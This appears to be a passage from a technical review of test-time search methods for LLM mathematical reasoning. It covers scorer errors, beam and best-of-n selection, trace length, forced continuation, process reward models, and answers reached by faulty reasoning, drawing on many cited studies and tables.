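Random errors can do more damage when they are heavy-tailed, meaning occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study such errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose that an error gives 1% of candidates a huge score, regardless of their quality. A pool of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If it does, the top-scoring candidate is no better than a random draw. As the pool grows, the quality of the top-scoring candidate can therefore rise at first and then fall back to its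 starting level.

As long as the scoring errors are unrelated to the candidates' quality, a better candidate is at least as likely to win as a worse one, however large the errors are. The chosen candidate is therefore, on average, no worse than one picked at random. Kwa and colleagues checked the scores that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 generated texts. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests that huge accidental errors are rare, but they doubt that a reward model's errors are independent of quality.

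Joo and Klabjan added random normal noise to a PRM's scores during beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy by 12.7% of its original value, and noise three times as large lowered it by 16.9%. Accuracy fell no further presumably because the model could solve many problems even when selection was nearly random.

### Errors that follow the candidate's features

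Selection can do worse than a random draw when the scorer systematically overrates some kind of bad candidate. Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions are right and 5% are repetitive, wrong and scored above everything else. A single draw is right 30% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 draws is right less than 1% of the time, because 100 draws almost always include a repetitive solution.

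Dalal and colleagues state that scoring errors are independent because the system samples and scores each candidate separately, but separate scoring doesn't ensure independence. A PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its error depends on the text and can vary with features such as length or fluency. Averaging repeated scores for a candidate removes only the part of the error that varies between calls. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated verifier calls as correlated, so some error remains however many calls a system averages.

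Perplexity has systematic errors of this kind. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the beam-search experiment. Perplexity favoured longer responses and those with no final answer, which often repeated themselves, stopped early or rambled. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it gets a good perplexity score.

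They then used several confidence measures for best-of-n selection on recent mathematics questions, leaving out responses with no answer. Accuracy stopped improving or fell after 16 samples for every measure except their own, self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from equal across the whole vocabulary, averaged over the response. It was largely unrelated to response length. Since the method compared only complete responses, pruning can't explain why accuracy stalled or fell with the other measures.

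Dalal and colleagues calculated perplexity over the prompt as well as the reasoning, which may have added a further bias towards length. Suppose that a 200-token prompt has an average log-probability of −2 per token and the reasoning has −0.3. The overall average is −1.66 after 50 tokens of reasoning and −1.43 after 100. The longer trace's tokens are no more probable, but it gets a better score because the prompt makes up less of the average. They do not report trace lengths, so it isn't clear whether this affected their results.

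Perplexity is sometimes a useful guide. In *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a system for scientific reasoning, correct answers mostly had lower perplexity than wrong ones. One round of reselection guided by perplexity raised the number of correct selections from 141 to 148, while reselection without it lowered the number. Perplexity may work better for comparing final answers than for choosing steps, or its errors may differ between models and tasks.

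A scorer can also be noisier for some candidates than for others. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found in *Improve Agents without Retraining* that programs trained to play Atari games often played worse when they looked one move ahead before acting, sometimes no better than at random. The programs' value estimates were less accurate for positions that were rare in training, so the highest estimates often belonged to unfamiliar moves.

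Suppose that familiar candidates have quality 1 and noise 0.5, and that equally common unfamiliar ones have quality 0 and noise 2. A candidate that scores 1 is familiar 82% of the time, but one that scores 4 is almost certainly unfamiliar. Here a higher score can mean lower quality, and a larger pool makes the choice worse. The programs' scores more than doubled in several games when the extra bonus for noisier moves was subtracted. This correction worked because the bonuses were unequal, whereas the beam-search formula assumes equal noise.

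Joo and Klabjan's maximin search is designed for cases where similar traces share scoring errors. It chooses a set of candidates with high total scores but subtracts a penalty for similarity, which keeps the beam from filling with versions of one overrated idea. The penalty is 2B for two identical candidates and 1.41B for two unrelated ones, where B reflects the likely size of the errors.

### How repeated pruning can lower accuracy

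The argument about random error covers a single selection, but beam search makes many. Pruning can make accuracy fall as the pool grows, even if the scorer makes no errors. Suppose half of all openings are type A, from which the model finishes correctly 50% of the time whatever it writes next. The other half are type B, from which it finishes correctly only 40% of the time, and the next step decides the outcome, because two in five continuations always succeed and the rest always fail. A search keeps one candidate per round and scores each candidate by the model's exact chance of success from it.

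With one candidate per round, the search succeeds 45% of the time. With two, it succeeds 53.5% of the time, because it sometimes starts from B and can then choose a good continuation. With 16, it nearly always starts from A, and accuracy drops to 50%. The scores are correct for a model that finishes without help, but they undervalue openings that would benefit most from further search.

Accuracy in this example never falls below the 45% of an unguided sample. The same is true whenever the scores estimate the model's unaided chance of success and each round's errors are random and unrelated to the candidates, because each selection is then at least as good on average as a random one. If the accuracy losses of Llama and Mistral under perplexity scoring are real, they point to systematic error, not just noise.

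Joo and Klabjan tested two models on four sets of mathematics problems, keeping either 4 or 16 partial solutions and sampling four continuations of each. The wider PRM-guided beam was more accurate in all eight comparisons, although some differences were tiny. Beam search guided by the model's own likelihood, at widths of 16 and 64, was never less accurate than greedy decoding. This is hard to reconcile with likelihood scores always having a useful width of 1, though the tasks and the baseline were different.

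### What would confirm the formula

A direct test would start by measuring D and s for each scorer. One way is to sample many completions from each partial solution, use their success rate as the partial solution's true quality, and compare that rate with its score. Dalal and colleagues suggest a simpler estimate based on how far apart the scores of right and wrong candidates are on problems with known answers.

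*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* provides a rough estimate for a different PRM. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. If c is this correlation and a share p of the solutions is right, the two-quality model gives

D/s = c / √(p(1 − p)(1 − c²))

With p = 0.7, close to the model's average accuracy, the ratio is about 1.3 near the end and 0.9 ten steps earlier. The formula then limits the pool to two or three candidates, so no beam wider than 1 should help. For a width of 4, it requires a ratio of 2.33, equivalent to a correlation of 0.73. If the PRM in the beam-search experiment was no more accurate than this one, the formula greatly underestimates the useful beam width. In the same tests, raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 neither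 improved nor clearly worsened a search that kept only the best one (71.6% against 71.2%).

The estimated ratio would have to predict the width at which accuracy peaks before anyone runs the wider searches. Testing this for a PRM requires widths well beyond 4. The experiment should also vary the pool size separately from the number of candidates kept, since both change with k in Dalal and colleagues' design.

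A test of the formula would also have to separate random from systematic scoring errors. Researchers could record the length, repetition and fluency of every candidate and check whether these predict the scorer's errors among candidates of equal quality. They could then add known amounts of random noise to an otherwise accurate scorer. If accuracy peaks and then falls at the predicted width, the formula describes a real limit. If accuracy only levels off, the drops seen with ordinary scorers must have another cause.

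## Search over models trained to reason at length

A reasoning model often makes several attempts at a problem within one trace. It may try a method, reach a contradiction, write "Wait", and go back to try something else. The model already compares alternatives and abandons bad ones this way, as an outside search does.

A model trained to reason at length may notice and correct a mistake that later steps in an ordinary solution would usually inherit, so a scorer that rejects the wrong step may discard a trace that would have reached a correct answer. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the number of times a trace contains the word "wait" rises almost linearly with its length, which suggests that a long trace is often one in which the model kept reconsidering. When they sampled five solutions per question, the longest was typically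 about twice as long as the shortest.

### Wider beams on AIME and GPQA

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested several search methods on eight open models, six of them reasoning models. The problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

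Widening the beam in beam search did not improve accuracy for any group of models. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. It fell more gently for the two models without reasoning training and stayed flat or fell for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The table compares a beam width of eight with a majority vote over eight independent traces. R1-32B is a smaller model that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

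| Model | AIME 2024, beam | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA, beam | GPQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 90.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 80.0% | 59.6% | 64.6% |

The vote leads partly because it combines eight answers, while beam search returns only one. That difference doesn't explain why beam search got worse as its width increased.

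Agarwal and colleagues describe the beam only as a set of partial outputs with high probability. They do not specify whether they ranked these by total probability or average probability per token, or how often the search compared them. The ranking method matters because total probability favours early endings, as it did in translation, while average probability can favour repetition. They also do not explain how they carried out beam search through the commercial API they used to run the models.

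There is little sign in the token counts that beam search shortened the reasoning. For QwQ-32B, beam search ran for about 13,400 tokens, and the eight independent traces averaged about 13,300. The corresponding figures were 12,400 and 11,200 for Qwen3-32B, and 4,400 and 4,000 for GPT-OSS-120B. The beam-search figures probably measure how long the search ran, so the traces it returned could have been shorter. Even so, there is no evidence of the collapse in length that very wide beams caused in translation.

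A loss of variety could also explain the results. The sequences kept by a token-level beam search often share most of their text, so eight of them may be little different from a single attempt. Searching for probable text may also suppress corrections, if a word such as "Wait" is usually less probable than a continuation of the current argument. Agarwal and colleagues did not test either explanation.

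### Returning the trace that finishes first

Zeng and colleagues found that correct solutions were shorter on average than incorrect ones to the same question, for every model and dataset they tested. This suggests scoring solutions by the length of their traces, which takes very little compute.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 traces per question from four reasoning models and compared the accuracy of the shortest, the longest and a random trace. The table shows averages over three sets of 30 competition problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

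| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The comparison leaves out traces that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing, many of which were stuck in loops, so the limit alone does not explain the low accuracy of the longest traces. But for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, the shortest trace was right less often than a random one (66.7% compared with 72.3%).

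Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method called short-m@k:

1. Start k traces in parallel.
2. Stop all of them as soon as m have finished reasoning.
3. Take a majority vote among those m, and settle ties in favour of the shortest trace.

With m = 1, LN-Super-49B reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed. The method also gets faster as k grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a trace that finishes early, while a full majority vote gets slower because it has to wait for the longest trace. For R1-32B with k = 5, short-3@k was 33% faster than a full vote and more accurate.

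For three of the four models, returning only the first trace to finish worked better than a full vote only until the budget reached 45,000 to 100,000 tokens per question. Voting among the first three to finish worked better than a full vote at every budget.

Returning the shortest trace is a form of best-of-n that scores traces by length, which is a weak criterion. Zeng and colleagues tested this method on 90 AIME problems. Their models included LIMO, another open reasoning model, and an earlier version of QwQ than the one in the previous table.

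| Model | Shortest of 2 | Shortest of 16 | Majority vote of 16 | Length-weighted vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 62.2% | 62.0% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
| R1-14B | 60.4% | 62.0% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| R1-1.5B | 27.6% | 26.2% | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| QwQ | 40.2% | 40.9% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| LIMO | 60.9% | 62.2% | 68.9% | 70.0% |

Drawing eight times as many solutions barely changed the accuracy of the shortest one. The last column shows the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, which they call Shortest Majority Vote. It gives each answer the score

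number of votes / log(average length of its solutions)

The logarithm keeps the effect of length small. Six votes for solutions averaging 4,000 tokens narrowly beat seven votes for solutions averaging 16,000, so length changes the result mainly when the vote is close. On AIME, dividing by the square of the length instead made four of the five models less accurate than they were with a plain vote.

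A plain majority vote remains the usual way to combine parallel attempts in evaluations of reasoning models. According to Hassid and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning both used it. Generating the attempts can be slow. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* that one NVIDIA B300, a top-end data-centre GPU, needs several hours to complete 512 traces from Qwen3-8B for a single AIME problem.

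### Whether shorter traces are better

Correct traces can be shorter than incorrect ones for the same question, even though hard questions need long traces. Hassid and colleagues divided the competition problems into three equal groups by each model's success rate. On the easiest problems, R1-32B's correct traces averaged 4,900 tokens and its incorrect traces averaged 13,700. Its correct traces on the hardest problems averaged 14,400 tokens, so a rule that rejected every trace longer than 14,000 would remove many of its correct answers to hard problems.

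On the hardest third of the GPQA questions, correct traces were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer. They averaged 7,100 tokens against 6,900 for incorrect ones with LN-Super-49B, 8,300 against 7,800 with R1-32B, and 11,100 against 10,600 with QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1, both averages were 17,900.

Agarwal and colleagues found larger differences between models. They classified problems as easy or hard by the average accuracy of all eight models, and traces as short or long relative to the median length for the model that produced them. The table gives the share of traces that were correct.

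| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| R1-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

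Agarwal and colleagues conclude that some reasoning models have a short horizon and do best with short traces, while GPT-OSS-120B, R1-32B and Qwen3-32B have a long horizon and do better with long traces on hard problems. They suggest that different reinforcement learning algorithms cause the split. But the advantage of long traces on hard problems is large only for Qwen3-32B. It is 5 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1 point for R1-32B. R1-32B was also trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which they classify as short-horizon.

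The method may also exaggerate the advantage of short traces. Agarwal and colleagues included only problems with both short and long traces, but harder problems can still supply more of the long ones. Suppose a model solves one problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, regardless of trace length. If the first has six short traces and two long ones, and the second has two short and six long, short traces will be right 65% of the time and long ones 35%.

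Token limits can also make long traces look less accurate than they are. Qwen3-235B-Instruct could write at most 5,000 tokens, and its traces averaged about 4,500, so many of its long traces were probably cut off before they gave an answer.

Selection by length can fail badly, as it did with Qwen3-32B. When Agarwal and colleagues took the model's answers from the traces that finished first among eight, accuracy was 40.0% on each of three AIME sets, while a majority vote scored between 73.3% and 90.0%. The selected traces were about 3,500 tokens long, compared with an average of about 11,200.

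Even where short traces are more accurate, length may be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of error. Suppose half of a model's traces solve a problem at the first attempt and stop. In the other half, the model notices that its first attempt failed and tries again, and 60% of these traces end with the right answer. The short traces are all right, so returning the shortest of several works well. But cutting every trace off after the first attempt would lower accuracy from 80% to 50%, because every trace that needed a second attempt would be wrong.

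### Cutting a trace off

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a trace has to stop early. On 60 AIME problems, their main model, the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B, was right 78.8% of the time with a limit of 64,000 tokens, 34.2% with 16,000 and 0.3% with 4,000. It never finished a trace within 4,000 tokens.

They then used Muennighoff and colleagues' method to force the model to answer at the limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 points on GPQA. Guessing among four options could account for up to 25 points of the GPQA gain. The rest suggests that the model could often have answered GPQA's science questions correctly long before it would have stopped, whereas most of AIME's competition problems needed more reasoning.

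Training under a limit has a longer-lasting effect. Developers usually cap the length of traces during reinforcement learning to save computation, and a trace that reaches the cap without an answer earns no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table compares the trained versions with the original model on AIME.

| Training cap | Accuracy at the cap | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens | Average length with a 64,000-token limit |
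|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +34.8 points | −30.2 points | 4,970 (original: 27,320) |
| 8,000 | +42.4 points | −24.6 points | 6,220 (original: 27,320) |

The trained models were much better than the original at the token limit they had trained with, but they gained little from higher limits. Two other small models showed the same pattern, which Zavidnyi and colleagues call budget internalization. It was less harmful on GPQA, where the version trained with the 8,000-token limit scored only 2.2 points below the original at the highest limit and used 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150.

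Fine-tuning the model on artificially truncated traces reproduced budget internalization, but fine-tuning it on naturally short ones did not. Hassid and colleagues had also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest of ten traces for each of 1,000 problems. It averaged 57.9% on the competition problems, compared with 56.3% after training on random traces and 56.0% after training on the longest.

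Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to imitate their own shortest correct traces. For each problem, the model writes eight traces, and each one earns

reward = α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × |length − target|

where the target is the length of the shortest correct trace, or the average length if none is correct. The target therefore rises on problems that the model can solve only with long traces. Across the mathematics tests, this training shortened the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by almost 80% and raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

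The settings weight length heavily. With α = 2 and β = 0.001, a correct trace 2,000 tokens longer than the target gets zero reward, the same as a wrong trace of exactly the target length. Yi and colleagues capped training traces at 5,000 or 6,000 tokens, depending on the model, and tested with a limit of 16,000. They did not test larger limits, where Zavidnyi and colleagues found the greatest losses.

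### Forcing a trace to continue

Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 reason longer by removing the end of a trace and appending "Wait". *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports a test of this method on AIME 2024 with the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model. As the number of forced continuations rose to 20, the average trace grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and accuracy fell steadily.

In one geometry problem, the model first reached the right answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens. It gave the same answer after two forced continuations. After the third, it tried another method, found a conflict between two of its calculations, and changed its answer to 15. According to the paper, the prompt to continue encourages the model to reconsider finished work instead of building on it.

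Larger models were less vulnerable under the same procedure, but size does not reliably predict vulnerability. AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 29.3% to 24.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 54.4% to 50.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one, but rose from 68.9% to 70.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one. However, *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that forced continuation made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could make a 70-billion-parameter one worse.

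Extra reasoning can improve accuracy up to a point and then reduce it. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model solved 82.2% of GSM8K problems with an average of 385 tokens, 87.3% with 1,100 and 70.3% with 15,980. Accuracy did not fall this way when the model generated parallel traces and the answer was chosen by majority vote.

The paper attributes both the rise and fall in accuracy to growing randomness in the model's answers. When the researchers resampled the final answer after each "Wait", the answers became more varied as the trace grew. Some variation can help a model that would otherwise settle on a wrong answer, but too much makes it lose right ones. The paper therefore calls the early gains an illusion, although accuracy does improve, even if the reasoning does not.

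Whether a revision helps depends on how often the model fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If a share a of the answers is right, and a revision fixes a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × b

If a model gets 70% of answers right at first and revision corrects 10% of its wrong answers, revision lowers accuracy when it also changes more than 4.3% of the right answers to wrong ones. This threshold falls as the model's initial accuracy rises.

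Zeng and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning up to 40 times on AIME problems. The share of answers that changed from wrong to right stayed below 10%. For QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, more answers changed from right to wrong than the reverse, and accuracy kept falling. The two larger R1 models and LIMO improved for about ten rounds and then levelled off. The larger R1 models most often repeated themselves, and kept 70% to 72% of their wrong answers.

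The word used to prompt the model can also affect accuracy. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a token trained to replace "Wait". The token raised accuracy by up to 4 points on datasets where ordinary forced continuation already helped, but gave no significant benefit on the others.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning does not restore what training under a token cap removes. Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted the final answers of the model trained with the 4,000-token cap and appended "Wait" up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy did not change.

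### Step scorers and mistakes that the model corrects

Many process reward models (PRMs) rest on the assumption that a solution cannot recover from a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states this as a formal rule: "any extension of an erroneous prefix remains erroneous". The rule works for checking whether a solution is free of mistakes, but in a search it can lead the PRM to reject a trace that the model is about to correct.

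*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PRMs make this mistake, using solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some had no wrong steps, while others contained mistakes that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM accepted the solutions as correct.

| PRM | No mistakes | Mistakes later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
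| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Selecting traces with such a scorer would make self-correction look rarer than it is. If half of a model's successful traces contained a corrected mistake, the share with one among successful traces that passed the scorer would be 47% with the Qwen PRM, 39% with Skywork and 25% with Math-Shepherd.

These tests used finished solutions, so they don't show how many traces a search would have pruned before the model could correct them. Measuring that would require completing the discarded traces. The damage could be greater in a live search, because the scorer evaluates the mistake before the model has written the correction.

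Yang, He and colleagues trained a new PRM on 1.7 million examples, labelling a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. In best-of-64 selection on MATH-500, this PRM reached 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next best. When the PRM instead chose among eight candidates at every step, its lead shrank to one point, 75.0% against 74.0%.

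Choosing at every step was also less accurate than choosing among finished solutions with similar compute, even though the new PRM was trained on better labels for corrections. A version of this PRM trained on less data reached 78.6% in best-of-8 selection, apparently on the same problems.

A PRM that estimates eventual success, like the one Snell and colleagues trained, could give a wrong step a high score if the model usually corrects it. Yang, He and colleagues regard this as a labelling error, because it marks wrong steps as right. But for pruning, the chance of eventual success is what matters. A practical difficulty is that the labels depend on which model completes the solution. Two models gave the same label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions.

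The loss from pruning traces that contain mistakes also depends on how often the model would have corrected those mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) separated each trace into the reasoning before its first candidate answer and the reflection after it. Training on traces with more reflection improved accuracy mainly by making the first answer right more often, not by teaching models to correct wrong ones. *FoE* (2026) found that when a trace contains several solutions, the later ones are worse at correcting errors than the first, more often leaving an error in place or making what the paper calls a fake correction. If models rarely make genuine recoveries, a PRM that rejects traces after a mistake will discard few that would have succeeded.

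### Selecting by confidence or internal state

Search can also use a model's confidence in its own text to choose which traces to continue. DeepConf, a method from 2025, stops a trace when the model's confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 initial traces. Yang, Luo and colleagues compared it with a plain majority vote of 256 traces, using three reasoning models and five sets of questions. DeepConf was more accurate in nine of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in five and equally accurate in one. Its main benefit was that it used 33% to 49% fewer tokens.

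Their own method, Gambit, is a form of step-level beam search that did improve accuracy. Its scorer is a small network that reads the model's internal state at the end of each step. The search works as follows:

1. Start 256 traces and let them run for 12,000 tokens before any selection, because early scores are unreliable.
2. Rank the traces by their average step score.
3. At regular intervals, drop the 16 lowest-scoring traces and start 16 new continuations from the highest-scoring ones.
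4. When the traces finish, take a vote weighted by their scores.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. STEP uses the same scorer to drop weak traces but does not replace them.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.7% | 50.8% | 68.2% |
| DeepConf | 90.0% | 58.3% | 67.6% |
| STEP | 86.7% | 61.7% | 66.9% |
| Gambit | 90.0% | 65.0% | 70.2% |

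Across all 15 comparisons, Gambit's lead over STEP ranged from 0 to 3.3 points. Since both methods use the same scorer, this lead is the best measure of what the new continuations add. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA, Gambit scored 68.2%, the same as STEP and just below DeepConf's 68.7%, so Yang, Luo and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe Gambit as strictly better than the alternatives.

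Gambit differs in almost every respect from the beam search that Agarwal and colleagues tested. It uses a trained scorer instead of text probability, waits before pruning, keeps hundreds of traces and ends with a vote. Comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters most. The large pool probably limits the harm from a bad pruning decision, because dropping 16 of 256 traces leaves 240 others.

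Gambit also produced longer traces. For the DeepSeek model on AIME 2026, the median finished trace had 35,800 tokens, compared with 16,500 under STEP. Yang, Luo and colleagues explain that Gambit makes long traces more common rather than lengthening individual ones. The 12,000-token rule probably contributes, because a trace that finishes before that point can never produce new continuations, while one that runs much longer can produce several. Gambit's vote was still 1.7 points more accurate than STEP's on those problems.

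## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

Most of the accuracy figures for mathematics in earlier sections come from programs that check only a model's final answer against the known one. Such a program would accept trace E in the cookie problem, which reached the right answer by accident. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the reasoning behind accepted answers to see how often it was faulty and whether search changed that.

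### Reading the solutions behind accepted answers

The test set had 100 problems from MATH-500, the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The models were three general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion.

Wang and colleagues tested best-of-n and weighted voting on AIME with the largest model of each family, using an outcome reward model to score solutions. They tested diverse verifier tree search and Monte Carlo tree search on the MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a process reward model (PRM) to guide both searches. The first method runs several separate beam searches. The second builds a tree of partial solutions by repeatedly following branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, adding new steps at the end, and updating the branch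 with the PRM scores of those steps. Since a vote returns an answer rather than a solution, the annotators read the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer.

A right answer counted as a false positive if its solution contained one of four kinds of error. The examples in this table come from the models' solutions.

| Error | What the model did | Why the answer was still right |
|---|---|---|
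| Skipped reasoning | Listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula, carried out none of them, and answered 245 | Unknown, since there is no working |
| Logical error | Assumed the values of a quadratic at three points without justifying them | The assumed case happens to be the extreme one |
| Calculation error | Gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of 3.847 | The problem needed only the whole-number part, 3 |
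| Conceptual error | Read a tower of 24 powers of 24 as a much shorter tower | Both numbers end in 6 |

Most of the false positives contained logical errors. Annotators accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake, and they could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. The error in the cube-root example did not affect the answer either, so the number of false positives depends partly on the annotators' judgement.

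### Whether search changed the rate

Under all four methods, accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether a program checked the final answers or people also checked the reasoning. The gap between the two measures remained at every sample size. Wang and colleagues conclude that search does not effectively reduce false positives, but their results don't show that search makes them more common among selected answers.

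The false positive rate, which is the share of accepted answers with faulty reasoning, can fall even if the gap between final-answer accuracy and human-checked accuracy persists. Suppose that accuracy rises from 20% to 40% by final answer and from 15% to 35% when people check the reasoning. The gap stays at 5 percentage points, but the false positive rate halves from 25% to 12.5%.

Search could leave the false positive rate (the share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning) unchanged, because training on final answers does not teach an outcome reward model to score a sound solution above a flawed one that reaches the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) should do better, but many PRMs also approve wrong steps. If a scorer favors both kinds of solution equally, their proportions among right answers to a given problem stay the same. More sampling also produces right answers to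 harder problems, and the largest Qwen model's false positive rate rose with difficulty.

False positives can change which model looks better. With best-of-256 on AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct got 27.8% of the answers right, but 16.0% of those were false positives. A version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers got 30.0% right, but 25.9% of those were false positives. Without the false positives, the first model solved 21 problems and the second solved 20, so the order reverses by only one problem.

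The general models had much higher false positive rates on AIME than the mathematical ones. Even the smallest Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped reasoning or made logical errors.

False positives were also longer. For the largest Qwen model, they were longer than the average solution with a right answer by 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. Harder problems produce both longer solutions and more false positives, so length may not cause the errors. But a scorer that gives long solutions higher scores could select more faulty ones. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found a similar pattern for final answers, with correct samples shorter than incorrect ones in every workload it tested.

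Wang and colleagues also ran a small check on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, using a weighted vote over 64 samples on AIME. Of 69 right answers, two had a faulty written solution after a correct reasoning trace. The annotators judged only the written solutions, many of which left out too much to check. The low count is therefore weak evidence about errors in the traces.

### Why coverage overstates ability most

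One lucky solution is enough for coverage to count a problem as solved. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem properly but reaches the right answer in 2% of its attempts. With 256 samples, it has a 99.4% chance of getting credit for the problem. With best-of-n, it gets credit only if the scorer picks one of the about five lucky solutions.

Wang and colleagues found that, for the largest Qwen model on AIME, coverage was far above best-of-n accuracy when a program checked the answers, but the difference shrank when people checked the reasoning. Even with a perfect scorer, the extra samples would therefore help less than the program-checked coverage implies.

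Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied this with more samples per problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards for correct final answers and tested it on AIME 2024. With 1,024 samples per problem, coverage was 57.9% when only the final answer had to be correct, but 26.7% when the reasoning also had to be sound. Coverage with sound reasoning levelled off at around 64 samples, while coverage by final answer kept rising.

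AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for 64% of the problems. Coverage of 57.9% at that sample size is therefore very weak evidence of mathematical ability.

The model was not just guessing, however. Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning and used beam search to collect 64 candidate answers per problem. The candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time.

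Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers during pretraining, which may explain what they call miracle steps, where a solution goes off track or fails and then gives the correct result with no derivation. The right answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives, though they acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation.

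Miracle steps made up 21 of the 131 classified errors. The other categories are mostly narrower types of logical error. One is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. Another is generalising from a few cases, such as testing a formula for n = 1 and concluding that it holds for every n.

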